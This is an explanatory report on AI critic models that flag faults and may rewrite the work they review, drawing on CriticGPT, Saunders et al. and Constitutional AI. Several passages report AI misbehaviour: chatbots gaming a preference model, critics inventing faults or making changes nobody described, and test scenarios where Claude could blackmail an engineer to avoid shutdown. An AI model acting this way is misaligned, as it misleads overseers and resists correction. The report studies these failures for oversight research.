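# Should an AI critic be allowed to fix what it criticizes?

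## What a critic may do, and why it matters

An AI critic is a model that looks for faults in a piece of work, such as a program, a proof or a summary. The critics discussed here are language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write both the work and the objections to it. Developers use critics to check finished work and to train other models. Reinforcement learning trains a model by strengthening whatever behaviour earns a higher reward, so a person or a program has to judge the behaviour, and human judges miss subtle mistakes. Critics that help those judges are part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people find hard to check unaided. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained critics for this purpose in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*.

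In a critique-only design, the critic reports faults but cannot change the work. In a critique-and-revise design, the critic, or the same model in a second step, also rewrites the work to fix them.

### One fault, five permission levels

*Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) introduced CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find errors in code. A short Python program in the paper shows why it matters what a critic may do. The program should open a file only if the file is inside a directory called /safedir. It works out the file's full path and checks whether that path starts with the characters "/safedir".

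CriticGPT's critique identified two holes in the check. A directory with a similar name, such as /safedir-old, passes because its name starts with the same characters. A symbolic link, a file system entry that points somewhere else, can lead from inside /safedir to a location outside it. The critique recommended using the function commonpath or a more robust method instead.

What happens next depends on the critic's permission level.

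| Permission level | What the critic does with the program | What still has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Score or block | Gives a low score or stops the release | The author must find the fault and repair it |
| Comment | Describes the two holes | The author must decide whether to act, and write the repair |
| Propose a change | Adds replacement lines to the comment | Someone must accept the lines |
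| Make a change that another approves | Edits the program | Someone else must approve the edited version |
| Make and approve a change | Edits the program and accepts the result | Nothing |

Suppose the critic swaps in commonpath and stops there. That function compares whole directory names, so /safedir-old no longer gets through. But the program still computes the full path with abspath, which only tidies the text of a path, according to the documentation for Python's *os.path*. Following symbolic links requires another function, realpath, so the link hole stays open. A second reader could notice this at the middle levels, but at the top level the program goes out with the approval of the same critic that reported the hole.

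Real systems fall at different points on this scale. The critic in *Artificial Organisations* (2026), a multi-agent AI writing system, scores drafts and comments on them but leaves the rewriting to another agent. GitHub's code reviewer, Copilot, comments by default, often attaches ready-made changes, and can pass a comment to a coding agent that makes the fix. Since September 2026, administrators can also let Copilot's review count towards the number of approvals a change needs, though this option is off by default (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026).

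### Author, critic, reviser, approver

Four roles are involved. The author (also called the generator, actor, executor or solver in papers) produces the work. The critic looks for faults in it, the reviser changes it after the critique, and the approver decides whether it is good enough to accept.

One model can fill several of these roles. Saunders and colleagues trained a single model to answer questions, criticize answers and refine them using a critique. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of self-correction research by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, divides the process into an initial response, feedback and refinement. It distinguishes same-model correction from cross-model correction, where a different model supplies the feedback or the refinement. The three stages don't include approval, and in many experiments the last version counts as the answer.

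What the critic has seen also matters. A model can review its own work in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation that contains the work but not the exchange that produced it. The reviewing agent in *CoWriter* (2026), a system for writing documents with AI, works roughly this way. It can read the current document and the stated goal but not the chat. *CoWriter* uses an older definition of a reviewer as someone who evaluates a document without taking part in writing it, which excludes a critic that also revises.

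Software teams have long had to settle the same question for people. They put changes in a pull request, or merge request, which colleagues inspect before it joins the main program. *Merge request approval settings*, a page in the documentation for the software platform GitLab, explains that by default the person who opens a merge request cannot approve it. Someone who only adds changes to it can, unless the project turns on a stricter setting. GitHub has a similar rule for AI work. When Copilot writes a pull request and asks a user to review it, that user's approval does not count towards the required number, and another reviewer has to approve.

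### Three worries about letting critics revise

A critic might defend its own fix. After it has rewritten the path check, any further review of the program is partly a review of its own work. An experiment can test whether a critic flags the same fault less often when the conversation presents the faulty text as the critic's own, a tendency called self-attribution bias. If it does, the link hole could survive a second review even though the critic is able to detect it.

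The critic may also change things that it did not report. For example, the new version might repair the path check but also change the error that the program raises, which another program relied on. Someone who reads the critique and only skims the code could then approve a change that nobody described. This can happen without any bias, even when every reported fault was real.

Letting a critic make fixes can also obscure who is responsible for what. After a few rounds, a program may contain lines from both the author and the critic, along with approvals given to an earlier version. If an attacker later gets in through the link hole, investigators need to know who wrote the check and who judged it safe. A critic that does both in one step may leave no separate record of either. Records of people's work can become unclear too. GitLab warns that when one user rebases another's changes (replays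 them on top of a newer version of the program), the history shows a new committer, and the person who wrote the changes may become able to approve their own work.

### Three arguments for letting them

A fix can test whether the critique was right. When a critic says a check is insecure and supplies a repaired program, people can run both versions. If the old one opens a file in /safedir-old and the new one refuses, the complaint was sound. A failed repair, however, does not show that the fault was imaginary. For example, the commonpath fix fails against symbolic links, even though the warning about them was correct. Failed repairs also seem to be common, judging by the research that Bressers (2026) discussed with one of its authors in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*.

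A critic's comments can be ignored. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two teams built from the same model on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. In one team, a reviewer sent objections to a solver, which could ignore them. In the other, three peers discussed a shared answer, and each could reject or revise it before all three approved it. The lone reviewer's warnings were more reliable, with 86 percent pointing to a real error, against 64 percent in the group. But its useful critiques changed the next answer only 33.6 percent of the time, against 93.5 percent in the group, and its team solved fewer problems (85.2 percent against 89.2).

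The peers, unlike the lone reviewer, were allowed to revise, but the two teams also differed in who saw what and in how they approved an answer. The gap between them therefore can't be attributed to revision rights alone, which limits the experiment as evidence for the critique-and-revise design. Requiring the solver to acknowledge each critique lowered final accuracy.

The last argument is that human repair time is scarce. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes an effort to find security flaws in important software with the model Claude Mythos Preview. As of the May report, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Many of those reports were recent, but the backlog has since grown. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed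 5,087 flaws of all severities and knew of patches for 629.

It is less clear that writing the patches takes most of the time. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), he complained that AI reports rarely contain fixes, but also noted that assessing a report takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick once he has confirmed the problem. For a project like curl, a critic allowed to revise would save the quicker part of the work. It could even add to the slower part, since someone has to check the patch as well. Skipping that check is risky. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) lists outages at Microsoft, Apple and the US Federal Aviation Administration in a single week of November, which suggest that hurried patches are breaking things.

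### Counting repairs and damage

Both sides of this dispute make claims about how often revision helps and how often it hurts. Where each piece of work is simply right or wrong, one formula keeps the account:

**Final accuracy = a + (1 − a)·r·p − a·f·d**

Here *a* is the share of answers that are right before the review. Recall, *r*, is the share of wrong answers that the critic flags, and *p* is the share of those flagged answers that the revision repairs. The false-rejection rate, *f*, is the share of right answers that the critic flags, and *d* is the share of those flagged answers that the revision damages. The middle term is the accuracy gained through the review, and the last term is the accuracy lost.

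*The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) gives the same identity in different notation. Earlier, *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) expressed accuracy after self-correction as a weighted sum of two abilities, keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones. The formula above can be rearranged into that form.

In an invented case, 60 of 100 answers are right. The critic flags 30 of the 40 wrong answers and 12 of the 60 right ones. Revision corrects 12 of the 30 flagged wrong answers and makes 6 of the 12 flagged right answers wrong. That leaves 60 + 12 − 6 = 66 right answers, or in the formula, 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66.

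If uptake falls by half, so that the reviser acts on half as many critiques and ignores good and bad ones alike, repairs drop from 12 to 6 and damage from 6 to 3. The total is then 63, three fewer right answers than before. The total falls only because the critic's repairs outnumbered its damage. If damage had outnumbered repairs, the same drop in uptake would have raised the total.

Whether revision repairs more answers than it damages depends heavily on how good the author already is. If the same critic, with the same rates, revises the work of an author who gets 90 of 100 answers right, it repairs 3 and damages 9, which leaves 84 right. This critic breaks even with an author who is right 75 percent of the time and does net harm with a better one.

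In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning in materials science, self-correction improved 233 answers and worsened 342 across five models. The loss was largest on the easy questions, where the models had the most right answers for self-correction to make wrong.

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, recorded all the counts the formula needs. One model, the author, answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. A critic then accepted or rejected each answer, and after a rejection the author received the critique and revised once. The critic was the same model as the author in one condition and a model from a different developer in another.

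| | Invented case | Tanveer: same model as critic | Tanveer: different model as critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before review, of 100 | 60 | 52 | 52 |
| Wrong answers flagged (*r*) | 30 of 40 | 41 of 48 | 27 of 48 |
| Flagged wrong answers repaired (*p*) | 12 of 30 | 9 of 41 | 12 of 27 |
| Right answers flagged (*f*) | 12 of 60 | 18 of 52 | 1 of 52 |
| Falsely flagged answers damaged (*d*) | 6 of 12 | 3 of 18 | 0 of 1 |
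| Right after revision | 66 | 58 | 64 |

The critic that found more errors produced the smaller gain. With 100 problems, only the rise from 52 to 64 is statistically significant. The rise to 58 could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two critics.

The entry of 3 in 18 is low only because the author ignored 15 of the critic's 18 false rejections. It changed the other three answers, which had been right, and all three became wrong. Had it obeyed every false rejection with the same result, the final score would have been 43, well below the 52 it started with. The author hid how bad the critic was by ignoring most of its mistakes, and it could not have done so if the critic had been allowed to make the changes itself.

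The count can be wrong for two reasons. First, the formula assumes that nobody changes an answer the critic has accepted, so neither *f* nor *d* includes damage from unannounced changes elsewhere in the work. Second, some apparent repairs come from the grading. If a marking program cannot read a model's first answer but can read its second, it records a repair even when the answer never changed. Chen and colleagues examined 12 combinations of model and task in which unreadable answers were common, and found that these format effects outweighed real changes of answer.

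## OpenAI's critics that comment and leave the judgement to people

A critic's false alarm damages a sound answer only if somebody acts on it. In 2022 and 2024, OpenAI published two studies of critics that wrote objections and left a person to decide which ones to keep and how to rate the work. Both studies aimed to improve the human ratings used to train models. The first also tested having the model revise its own answer.

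### One model, six tasks

Saunders and colleagues worked mainly with summaries that answer a question about one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They collected over 6,000 questions and summaries, on more than 2,000 passages, from contractors whom OpenAI calls labelers. The labelers also supplied examples of five other tasks, and the researchers trained a single language model to imitate the labelers on all six. The paper illustrates most of the tasks with a question about the setting of a story, in which a quiet king turns out to be Steve from the video game Minecraft.

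| Task | What the model receives | What it produces | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base task | Question | Answer | A medieval kingdom |
| Critiqueability | Question, answer | Yes or no: does the answer have flaws? | Yes |
| Critique | Question, answer | A flaw, described in words | The answer should mention the video game |
| Helpfulness | Question, answer, critique | Yes or no: is the critique valid and helpful? | Yes |
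| Conditional refinement | Question, answer, critique | A new answer that deals with the critique | A medieval kingdom in Minecraft |
| Direct refinement | Question, answer | A better answer, written without a critique | (not shown) |

The same model was trained on all the tasks, so the critic had the same abilities as the author. In the two yes-or-no tasks, the researchers used the model's probability of "yes" as a score to rank answers by how likely they were to contain flaws, and critiques by how likely they were to help. In the critique task, the model had to name a flaw even when the answer was perfect, so it was certain to raise some false alarms.

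### Eight critiques on the screen

In the main experiment, labelers received a summary and listed as many different faults as they could find, reading only as much of the passage as they needed. Some also saw eight critiques from the model, with duplicates removed and the most promising first. They could copy these critiques into their own lists and edit them. The summaries came from the model, from labelers doing an honest job, and from labelers who had deliberately planted a flaw that was hard to spot.

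Labelers found about 50 percent more faults with the critic's help. On the model's own summaries, they found something to criticize 78 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent without help, and their average rating of the summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 on a scale where 7 means perfect.

A lower rating is not necessarily more accurate, because seeing eight objections could persuade people to dislike a good summary. The planted flaws help to settle this, because the people who planted them knew what was wrong. Labelers found these flaws 45 percent of the time with help and 27 percent without it. The people who planted the flaws also checked the other labelers' critiques, and judged 71 percent valid when the labelers had help and 73 percent when they did not. So the extra objections were about as sound as the ones people found unaided, at least on the misleading summaries.

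The labelers mostly chose from the model's list and edited only 15.3 percent of the critiques they adopted. In an earlier trial, labelers found 0.74 faults per summary with no help, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight, in roughly six minutes each time, which suggests that the length of the list mattered.

Finding more faults did not clearly make people better at choosing between summaries. In another experiment, labelers compared summaries, and the researchers checked their choices against the combined view of five unassisted people. Critiques written by people significantly improved the labelers' accuracy, while critiques written by the model brought small gains that could have been noise. The researchers dropped this set-up because it needed too much labelling.

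### When the model revised its own answers

The same paper tests the critique-and-revise design. A single model wrote an answer, criticized it and rewrote it in response to the critique. It then scored both versions for critiqueability and kept the one it rated less likely to be flawed. The paper mainly compares this method with direct refinement, in which the model rewrites the answer without first writing a critique.

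For large models, both kinds of revision produced better answers than the originals. Small models gained little or nothing, and they did very badly at revising from critiques when the researchers made them keep every revision.

Revision guided by a critique appeared to beat direct refinement only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one with the highest helpfulness score. A single, unselected critique gave no clear advantage. This fits with the model's training, in which all the examples of revision responded to critiques written by people, which were better than its own.

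The advantage also shrinks when the methods use similar amounts of computation. Writing eight critiques and revising from the best one takes roughly as much computation as writing eight fresh answers and keeping the best, and the two methods did about equally well. Revising the same answer eight times without a critique and keeping the best version may have done better than either. The results are noisy, but they give little reason to write a critique if the only goal is a better summary. A critique is still useful to a person who has to judge the summary, because they can use it to see where to look.

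### Faults that a model detects but does not explain

A comment-only critic can pass on only what it can put into words. Saunders and colleagues tried to measure how much that leaves out. They had the model write two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways:

- For detection, they chose the answer that the model scored as less likely to be flawed.
- For critique, the model criticized both answers, a person judged how valid and severe each criticism was, and the answer with the less serious fault won.

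If detection picks better answers than critique does, the model is sensitive to faults that its critiques don't convey. This happened with summaries, where the gap stayed about the same size as models grew, and with a logic puzzle. Critiques did better than detection on addition problems and a reading test, but there the critique method had help from an automatic checker, which judged each critique with access to the right answers.

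The gap in summaries may not be entirely hidden knowledge about faults. The researchers suggest that a model could recognize a labeler's writing style and learn that this labeler's answers tend to be poor, without seeing what is wrong with a particular answer.

Still, this kind of gap is an argument for letting the model revise, because a reviser can avoid a fault it cannot describe. The gap may also help explain why eight direct refinements did so well, since the model chose among them with its detection score and never had to state an objection. But this kind of repair does little for oversight. The labeler would receive a better summary but no explanation of what was wrong with the old one.

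Saunders and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to have people judge critiques instead of editing answers, which they borrowed from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. People who train a model by editing its answers must be able to produce the better answer themselves. If they only have to recognize a valid critique, they can supervise harder problems, including ones they could not solve, by rewarding answers to which no valid objection exists. They add that edits could still be very powerful where the model's ability is the limiting factor. The argument covers only edits made by people, not a model that revises while a person judges the result.

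### Planting bugs to train CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied critiques of code rather than summaries. They trained their critic, CriticGPT, with reinforcement learning instead of imitation.

Nobody knows every bug in an ordinary program, so contractors who compare two critiques of it may not notice what both have missed. They also often disagree about which critique is better. OpenAI's researchers therefore began by paying contractors to plant bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. After each edit, the contractor described the bug as if they had caught it in a review. Contractors also ran an existing critic on the program and were asked to confirm that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which kept the bugs subtle.

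The contractor then ranked four critiques of the altered program, three from models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug. A reward model learned to predict such rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to earn higher predicted scores. The training therefore favored critiques that people would rank highly, regardless of whether they led to a working repair. Later researchers have trained critics on whether their critiques lead to working repairs.

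Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests than critics whose training included planted bugs, even on bugs that had occurred naturally.

The ranking step also showed that contractors typically rated their own bug descriptions higher than independent raters did. For the evaluation, the researchers let contractors write critiques but not rate their own, and hid whether a person or a model had written each one. The training data did not have this protection, but the harm may have been limited, because an overrated human entry would not by itself change the order of the three model critiques.

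### More bugs found, more bugs invented

The more problems a critique lists, the more likely it is to include the real one, and also the more likely it is to include something false or trivial. McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure to control this trade-off. Each comment in a critique begins by quoting a passage of the code. The procedure makes the critic start a quotation, generates four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest and extends those with another quotation. After four rounds it has 28 candidate critiques, and it picks the one with the highest value of:

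**reward model's score + length setting × number of quoted passages**

At a higher length setting, the critic tends to write longer critiques, finding more real bugs but also reporting more that don't exist. OpenAI can change the setting without retraining the critic. The researchers did not know which setting would be best for training other models, because testing each one would have required a separate round of data collection and training.

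OpenAI then compared CriticGPT with people on naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT's code that an earlier reviewer had caught. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique in 62.8 percent of comparisons. (The 63 percent in OpenAI's announcement is a different result, how often CriticGPT's critiques were preferred to ChatGPT's.) On planted bugs, contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80 percent of the time.

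The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and spent around 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to shorter reviews, followed by gaps in specialist knowledge and the difficulty of some of the bugs. They present these contractors as typical of the people who trained ChatGPT, not as the best reviewers available.

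### What people deleted

In the team condition, contractors opened a review form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. They often kept comments unchanged or removed them, and less often reworded them or added their own.

This probably explains why the teams invented fewer bugs than the critic alone. People deleted some of the false comments, and since they added few comments of their own, their reviews covered about as much as the critic's. The teams still invented more bugs than people working without help. But for the same coverage, the teams made fewer false claims than the search procedure could at any setting.

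The gain was more in accuracy than in overall appeal. Contractors preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided people 60.4 percent of the time, about as often as they preferred CriticGPT's alone.

Deleting a comment is easy because it doesn't change the program. On the path-checking program from the start of this report, CriticGPT found the two security holes, but it also criticized the program for opening files only for reading, since some users might need to write to them. The paper presents this as an example of the critic overstating less important issues. A contractor can delete that comment with a click. If the critic could edit the program, it might have added write access that nobody had asked for, and the contractor would have had to notice and undo it.

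### Where comments still mislead

Leaving the decision to a person protects the work only if the person can tell a real fault from an invented one, which can be hard. In another example from the paper, CriticGPT reviewed a short encryption program and warned about the name under which the program imports a library and about a security tag that the program discards. The paper notes that at least one of the comments is a hallucination, a fault the critic made up, but does not specify which. A reader who does not know the library would have trouble working it out. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing invented faults, but gave no figure.

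The same concern applies to one of the paper's most striking results. The researchers ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the reviewer decided that the critique had found something that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers without critiques gave "flawless" answers substantially lower ratings only 6 percent of the time. Some of the difference must come from selection, since the 24 percent covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. Some could also come from persuasion, because the answers had no planted faults against which to check the reviewers' decisions.

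In a test with known right answers, however, critiques did not significantly help contractors pick the correct solution. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, along with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to choose and could not run the code. The researchers suspected that the test put the critic at a disadvantage, since they had sampled many solutions to find a suitable pair but only one critique for each. They also used an early critic without the search procedure.

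McAleese and colleagues also studied the gap between detection and critique. They trained separate detectors to predict whether a program contained a planted bug. In the 10 percent of cases where the best detector was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the bug about 54 percent of the time. A detector's score is therefore a poor measure of everything a model could report, and the size of the gap remains uncertain.

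Even sound comments can draw attention away from other faults. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed code, either from scratch or starting from an automated review. Those given an automated review kept 89 percent of the issues the language model raised and concentrated on the places it pointed to, which may have led them to overlook problems elsewhere. The automated reviews did not save time and had little effect on how many serious problems the developers found.

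Neither OpenAI study trained a new author model on ratings from people assisted by critics to see whether it wrote better summaries or code. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training, and warned that critics might introduce consistent biases. The programs in their study were short, whereas a deployed reviewer, such as the one OpenAI later built, has to handle changes across many files.

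### Critiques, evidence and ready answers

Saunders and colleagues did not compare critiques with other forms of help. A direct comparison would show one group of people a critique, another a corrected version and a third both. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 come close, but none has all three groups.

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) gave people school mathematics questions that were too hard for most of them. Working alone, they got 43.75 percent right. They got 68.75 percent right when they could study two answers from a large language model, and 70.31 percent when they also saw two AI critiques of those answers. The critiques therefore added one more correct answer in every 64. On an English test with a smaller model, critiques raised accuracy by more, from 59.38 to 67.19 percent. Each critique ended with its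 own answer, so the critiques were partly corrections.

Pointing to faults without fixing them has produced modest results in translation. In *QE4PE* (2025), translators corrected machine translations in which highlights marked likely errors. The best-case highlights produced the clearest improvement, in translations from English into Italian, and the paper describes the gains as narrow.

Ready answers help more, but mainly when they are right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI model's two most likely answers, with explanations, to questions on which the model had little confidence. Human accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, about level with the AI's own 37.7. People gained 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on those it got wrong. The improvement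 came mostly from people adopting good suggestions, and they did not get much better at catching bad ones.

Showing people arguments for both answers can make them defer less to a chatbot. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people answer questions with help from a chatbot that was right 75 percent of the time. They scored 71 percent, which is lower than if they had always accepted its answer. Half of them first read arguments for both possible answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis, that half did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong.

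*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) reports a larger effect among people who had to choose which legal provision a piece of online content violated. It tested "evaluative" assistance, which usually means setting out evidence for and against the options without recommending one. When the AI was wrong, this assistance raised the share of correct choices by 28 percentage points compared with a conventional recommendation with an explanation.

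*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed comparison. People checked factual claims in AI-written text, and each group saw a different amount of an AI fact-checker's work. The main results cover 280 sentences that the AI was unsure about.

Showing people search results and quoted evidence, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0 percent with the evidence and 61.5 percent without help, so the evidence did no measurable harm. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86 percent when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than those without help when it was wrong.

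A corrected version, like a verdict, gives the reader a finished conclusion, so it may encourage the same overreliance. Unlike a verdict, it also shows exactly what the critic wants to change, if the reader can compare it with the original. It is still unclear which effect is stronger, and the answer may depend on the reader's experience. When Jain and colleagues repeated part of their experiment after the raters had gained practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people less accurate overall than working alone.

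## Constitutional AI: a model that criticizes and rewrites its own answers

In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model criticizes its own answers and rewrites them, and the rewritten answers become training data. OpenAI's contractors could delete a bad comment before anyone acted on it, but here no person checks the criticisms before the model acts on them. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used the method to make a chatbot less harmful without asking people to label harmful answers.

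### From a harmful answer to a training example

The researchers began with a model that they had trained to be helpful and nothing more, so it often went along with harmful requests. They then gathered prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. People had written about 42,000 of these, and a language model produced another 140,000. Each prompt went through the same steps:

1. The model answers the prompt.
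2. An instruction asks the model what is harmful about its answer, and the model writes a critique.
3. Another instruction asks it to rewrite the answer without the harm, and the model writes a revision.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat on the new answer, for four rounds in all.

The instructions come from the "constitution", a set of 16 principles that the researchers wrote. Each round uses one principle, chosen at random. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so the researchers also showed it worked examples of both.

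The researchers then fine-tuned a model, which means they trained an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Each example paired a prompt with one of its revised answers, without the critiques. The researchers also included ordinary helpful answers so that the new model would stay useful. The same model had written, criticized and revised the answers, and the paper describes no step for checking or approving individual revisions before training.

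An appendix shows all four rounds for one prompt, a request for advice on stealing from a grocery store. The first answer suggested going when the store is busy and taking small items.

| Round | Critique | What the revision changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The answer gives practical help with a crime | Replaced the advice with a warning against theft and a suggestion to try food banks |
| 2 | The answer is perfect | Reworded a few phrases |
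| 3 | The answer should say that theft is illegal (it already did) and discourage it more strongly | Added that theft harms others and the thief, and a plea not to commit a crime |
| 4 | Talk of illegality may be too intense for young children (the prompt mentions none) | Removed the statement that theft is illegal |

The first round produced most of the improvement, which was typical. The fourth arguably made the answer worse, because it removed a true and relevant fact to protect a hypothetical reader. The researchers trained on revisions from every round, so an answer like that could have become a training example.

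On average, harmlessness scores rose with each revision while helpfulness scores fell. The scores came from preference models, which learn from human choices to predict which answers people will prefer. Bai and colleagues warn that high scores are less reliable. Paid workers who chatted with the fine-tuned model found it less harmful than the helpful-only model, but more harmful than one trained on human judgements of both helpfulness and harm.

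### A stage that only compares

In the next stage, the critic compares answers but cannot revise them. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a prompt, and a separate feedback model picks the less harmful one under a randomly chosen principle. The researchers recorded the probability the feedback model gave to each answer, so that the result reflected how close the choice was.

They trained a new preference model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. They then used reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to earn higher scores from that preference model. Constitutional AI therefore uses both designs, first a model that rewrites answers without anyone's approval and then a model that can only choose between answers.

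Comparing two answers from a chatbot only identifies the better one, and if the chatbot always explains how to steal, both will be bad. Bai and colleagues included revision mainly because it produces answers that the original model would rarely have given. This shifts the chatbot's range of answers before reinforcement learning begins, so that stage needs less trial and error to find good ones.

The workers judged the resulting chatbots significantly less harmful than both the model trained only on revisions and the models trained on human feedback. These chatbots all started from the model trained on revisions, so the result does not show how harmless a chatbot trained on comparisons alone would be.

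Even though the critic could no longer revise answers, chatbots that were trained for too long learned to exploit the preference model. They became too harsh, or added stock reassurances to most of their answers to harmful prompts.

### Revising without a critique

Bai and colleagues also tried asking directly for a revision, without a critique. For small models, revisions that followed a critique scored better on harmlessness. For large models, the paper's text reports no noticeable difference, but the graph's caption says revisions with critiques were always slightly better.

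One likely reason for the small difference is that the revision request already describes the change to make. In the paper's main example, the change is to remove anything harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. A capable model may not need to list the faults first. Saunders and colleagues likewise found no clear advantage for revisions based on a single, unselected critique.

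The comparison used a preference model to score the revisions themselves. The researchers used critiqued revisions for everything else in the paper, so the comparison does not show whether a chatbot trained on direct revisions would have behaved differently.

The benefit for small models has some more recent support. *CriticGen* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, to evaluate and rewrite answers. The model improved 73.5 percent of answers when its training examples contained scores, reasons and suggestions as well as rewrites, compared with 62.4 percent when they contained only rewrites. Removing just the reasons, or just the suggestions, lowered the percentage about as much as training on rewrites alone.

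### Does the critique explain the revision?

Although large models gain little from critiques, Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they may make the model's reasoning more transparent. They also suggested that this kind of reasoning might help models find subtler harms.

Observations in "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" cast doubt on the transparency argument. In samples from the paper's largest model, the critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. An answer can improve after a mistaken critique, so the improvement does not show that the critique was right. A person who reads the critique to learn why the text changed may therefore get the wrong reason.

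A mistaken critique can still cause a change. In the grocery example, the young children are imaginary, but they are the obvious reason the last revision no longer says that theft is illegal. The second critique is a fair verdict on the answer, but it doesn't explain the rewording that followed. Whether a critique is true is a separate question from whether it explains the revision, and a better harmlessness score isn't enough to settle either one.

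A more direct test is to change the critique and see whether the revision changes with it. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) sets out a similar test for tasks such as grading a student's answer with a rubric, in which researchers alter the rubric scores the model wrote down and check whether its final grade changes to match. *RFEval* (2026) calls the property being tested causal influence, meaning that the stated reasons determine the answer rather than merely accompany it. Bai and colleagues did not report such a test. For safety revisions, researchers could replace the critique with one that describes a different fault and count how often the revision addresses that fault.

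Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, used an AI judge to rate how faithfully revisions followed their critiques on writing tasks. Larger critics wrote better critiques, but on average the revisions followed them barely more closely and improved barely more. When a larger model revised from the same critique, the revisions followed it much more closely and improved much more. A big improvement may therefore be due more to the reviser than to the critique.

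Developers can try to tie the revision to the critique. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), the critic has to list the changes it requires, and the reviser is told to use only that critique. The reviser may not follow this instruction, but a reader can check the revision for changes that aren't on the list.

Even an unreliable critique can help a developer understand a revision. Without the critique's remark about young children, a reader of the grocery transcript would have trouble guessing why the revision dropped the point about the law.

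### Judging the revisions instead

Defenders of the method can reply that the revisions are only training data. No user acts on an individual revision, and the chatbot never trains on the critiques. Developers can filter out bad revisions, train on the rest and test the resulting chatbot before anyone relies on it. A wrong critique is then harmless if the revised answer is sound.

This is a good defence of the 2022 results, because they rest on more than 18,000 comparisons in which people judged the finished models' behaviour, and none of those judgements depended on a critique being right. It works as a general defence only if the filters and tests can detect what the revisions changed. A filter for harmful content would accept the last grocery answer, because leaving out the law does not make the answer harmful.

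Tests can also give false reassurance. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tried to stop the company's model Claude from misbehaving in invented scenarios, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training on similar scenarios lowered the rate of misbehaviour in the test, but not on separate measures the researchers had held back.

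### How laboratories use rewriting now

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these training methods, notes that Constitutional AI is best known for its comparison stage, but that developers widely use methods from the revision stage to generate and filter training data. Anthropic still uses both kinds of data. When it published a new constitution in January 2026, it said that Claude writes responses in line with the document and ranks possible responses, and that it can use both to train later models. It also said its approach had changed significantly since 2023.

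Kutasov and colleagues found that rewriting answers before training on them greatly reduced misbehavior. Their most effective chat training set consisted of conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. Claude drafted each answer, and a new instance of Claude reviewed it against the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. Without the rewrite, the trained model misbehaved in 19 percent of tests, which they describe as a 19-fold difference from the model trained on rewritten answers.

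The experiment removed the review and the rewrite together, so it does not show whether the review helped. It does show that revision can help a great deal when the output is used as training data. Anthropic's instructions for a related set of documents fix two weaknesses of the 2022 procedure. The reviewing model lists the problems it finds but is allowed to copy a good document unchanged, and a later scoring step removes documents that are still not good enough.

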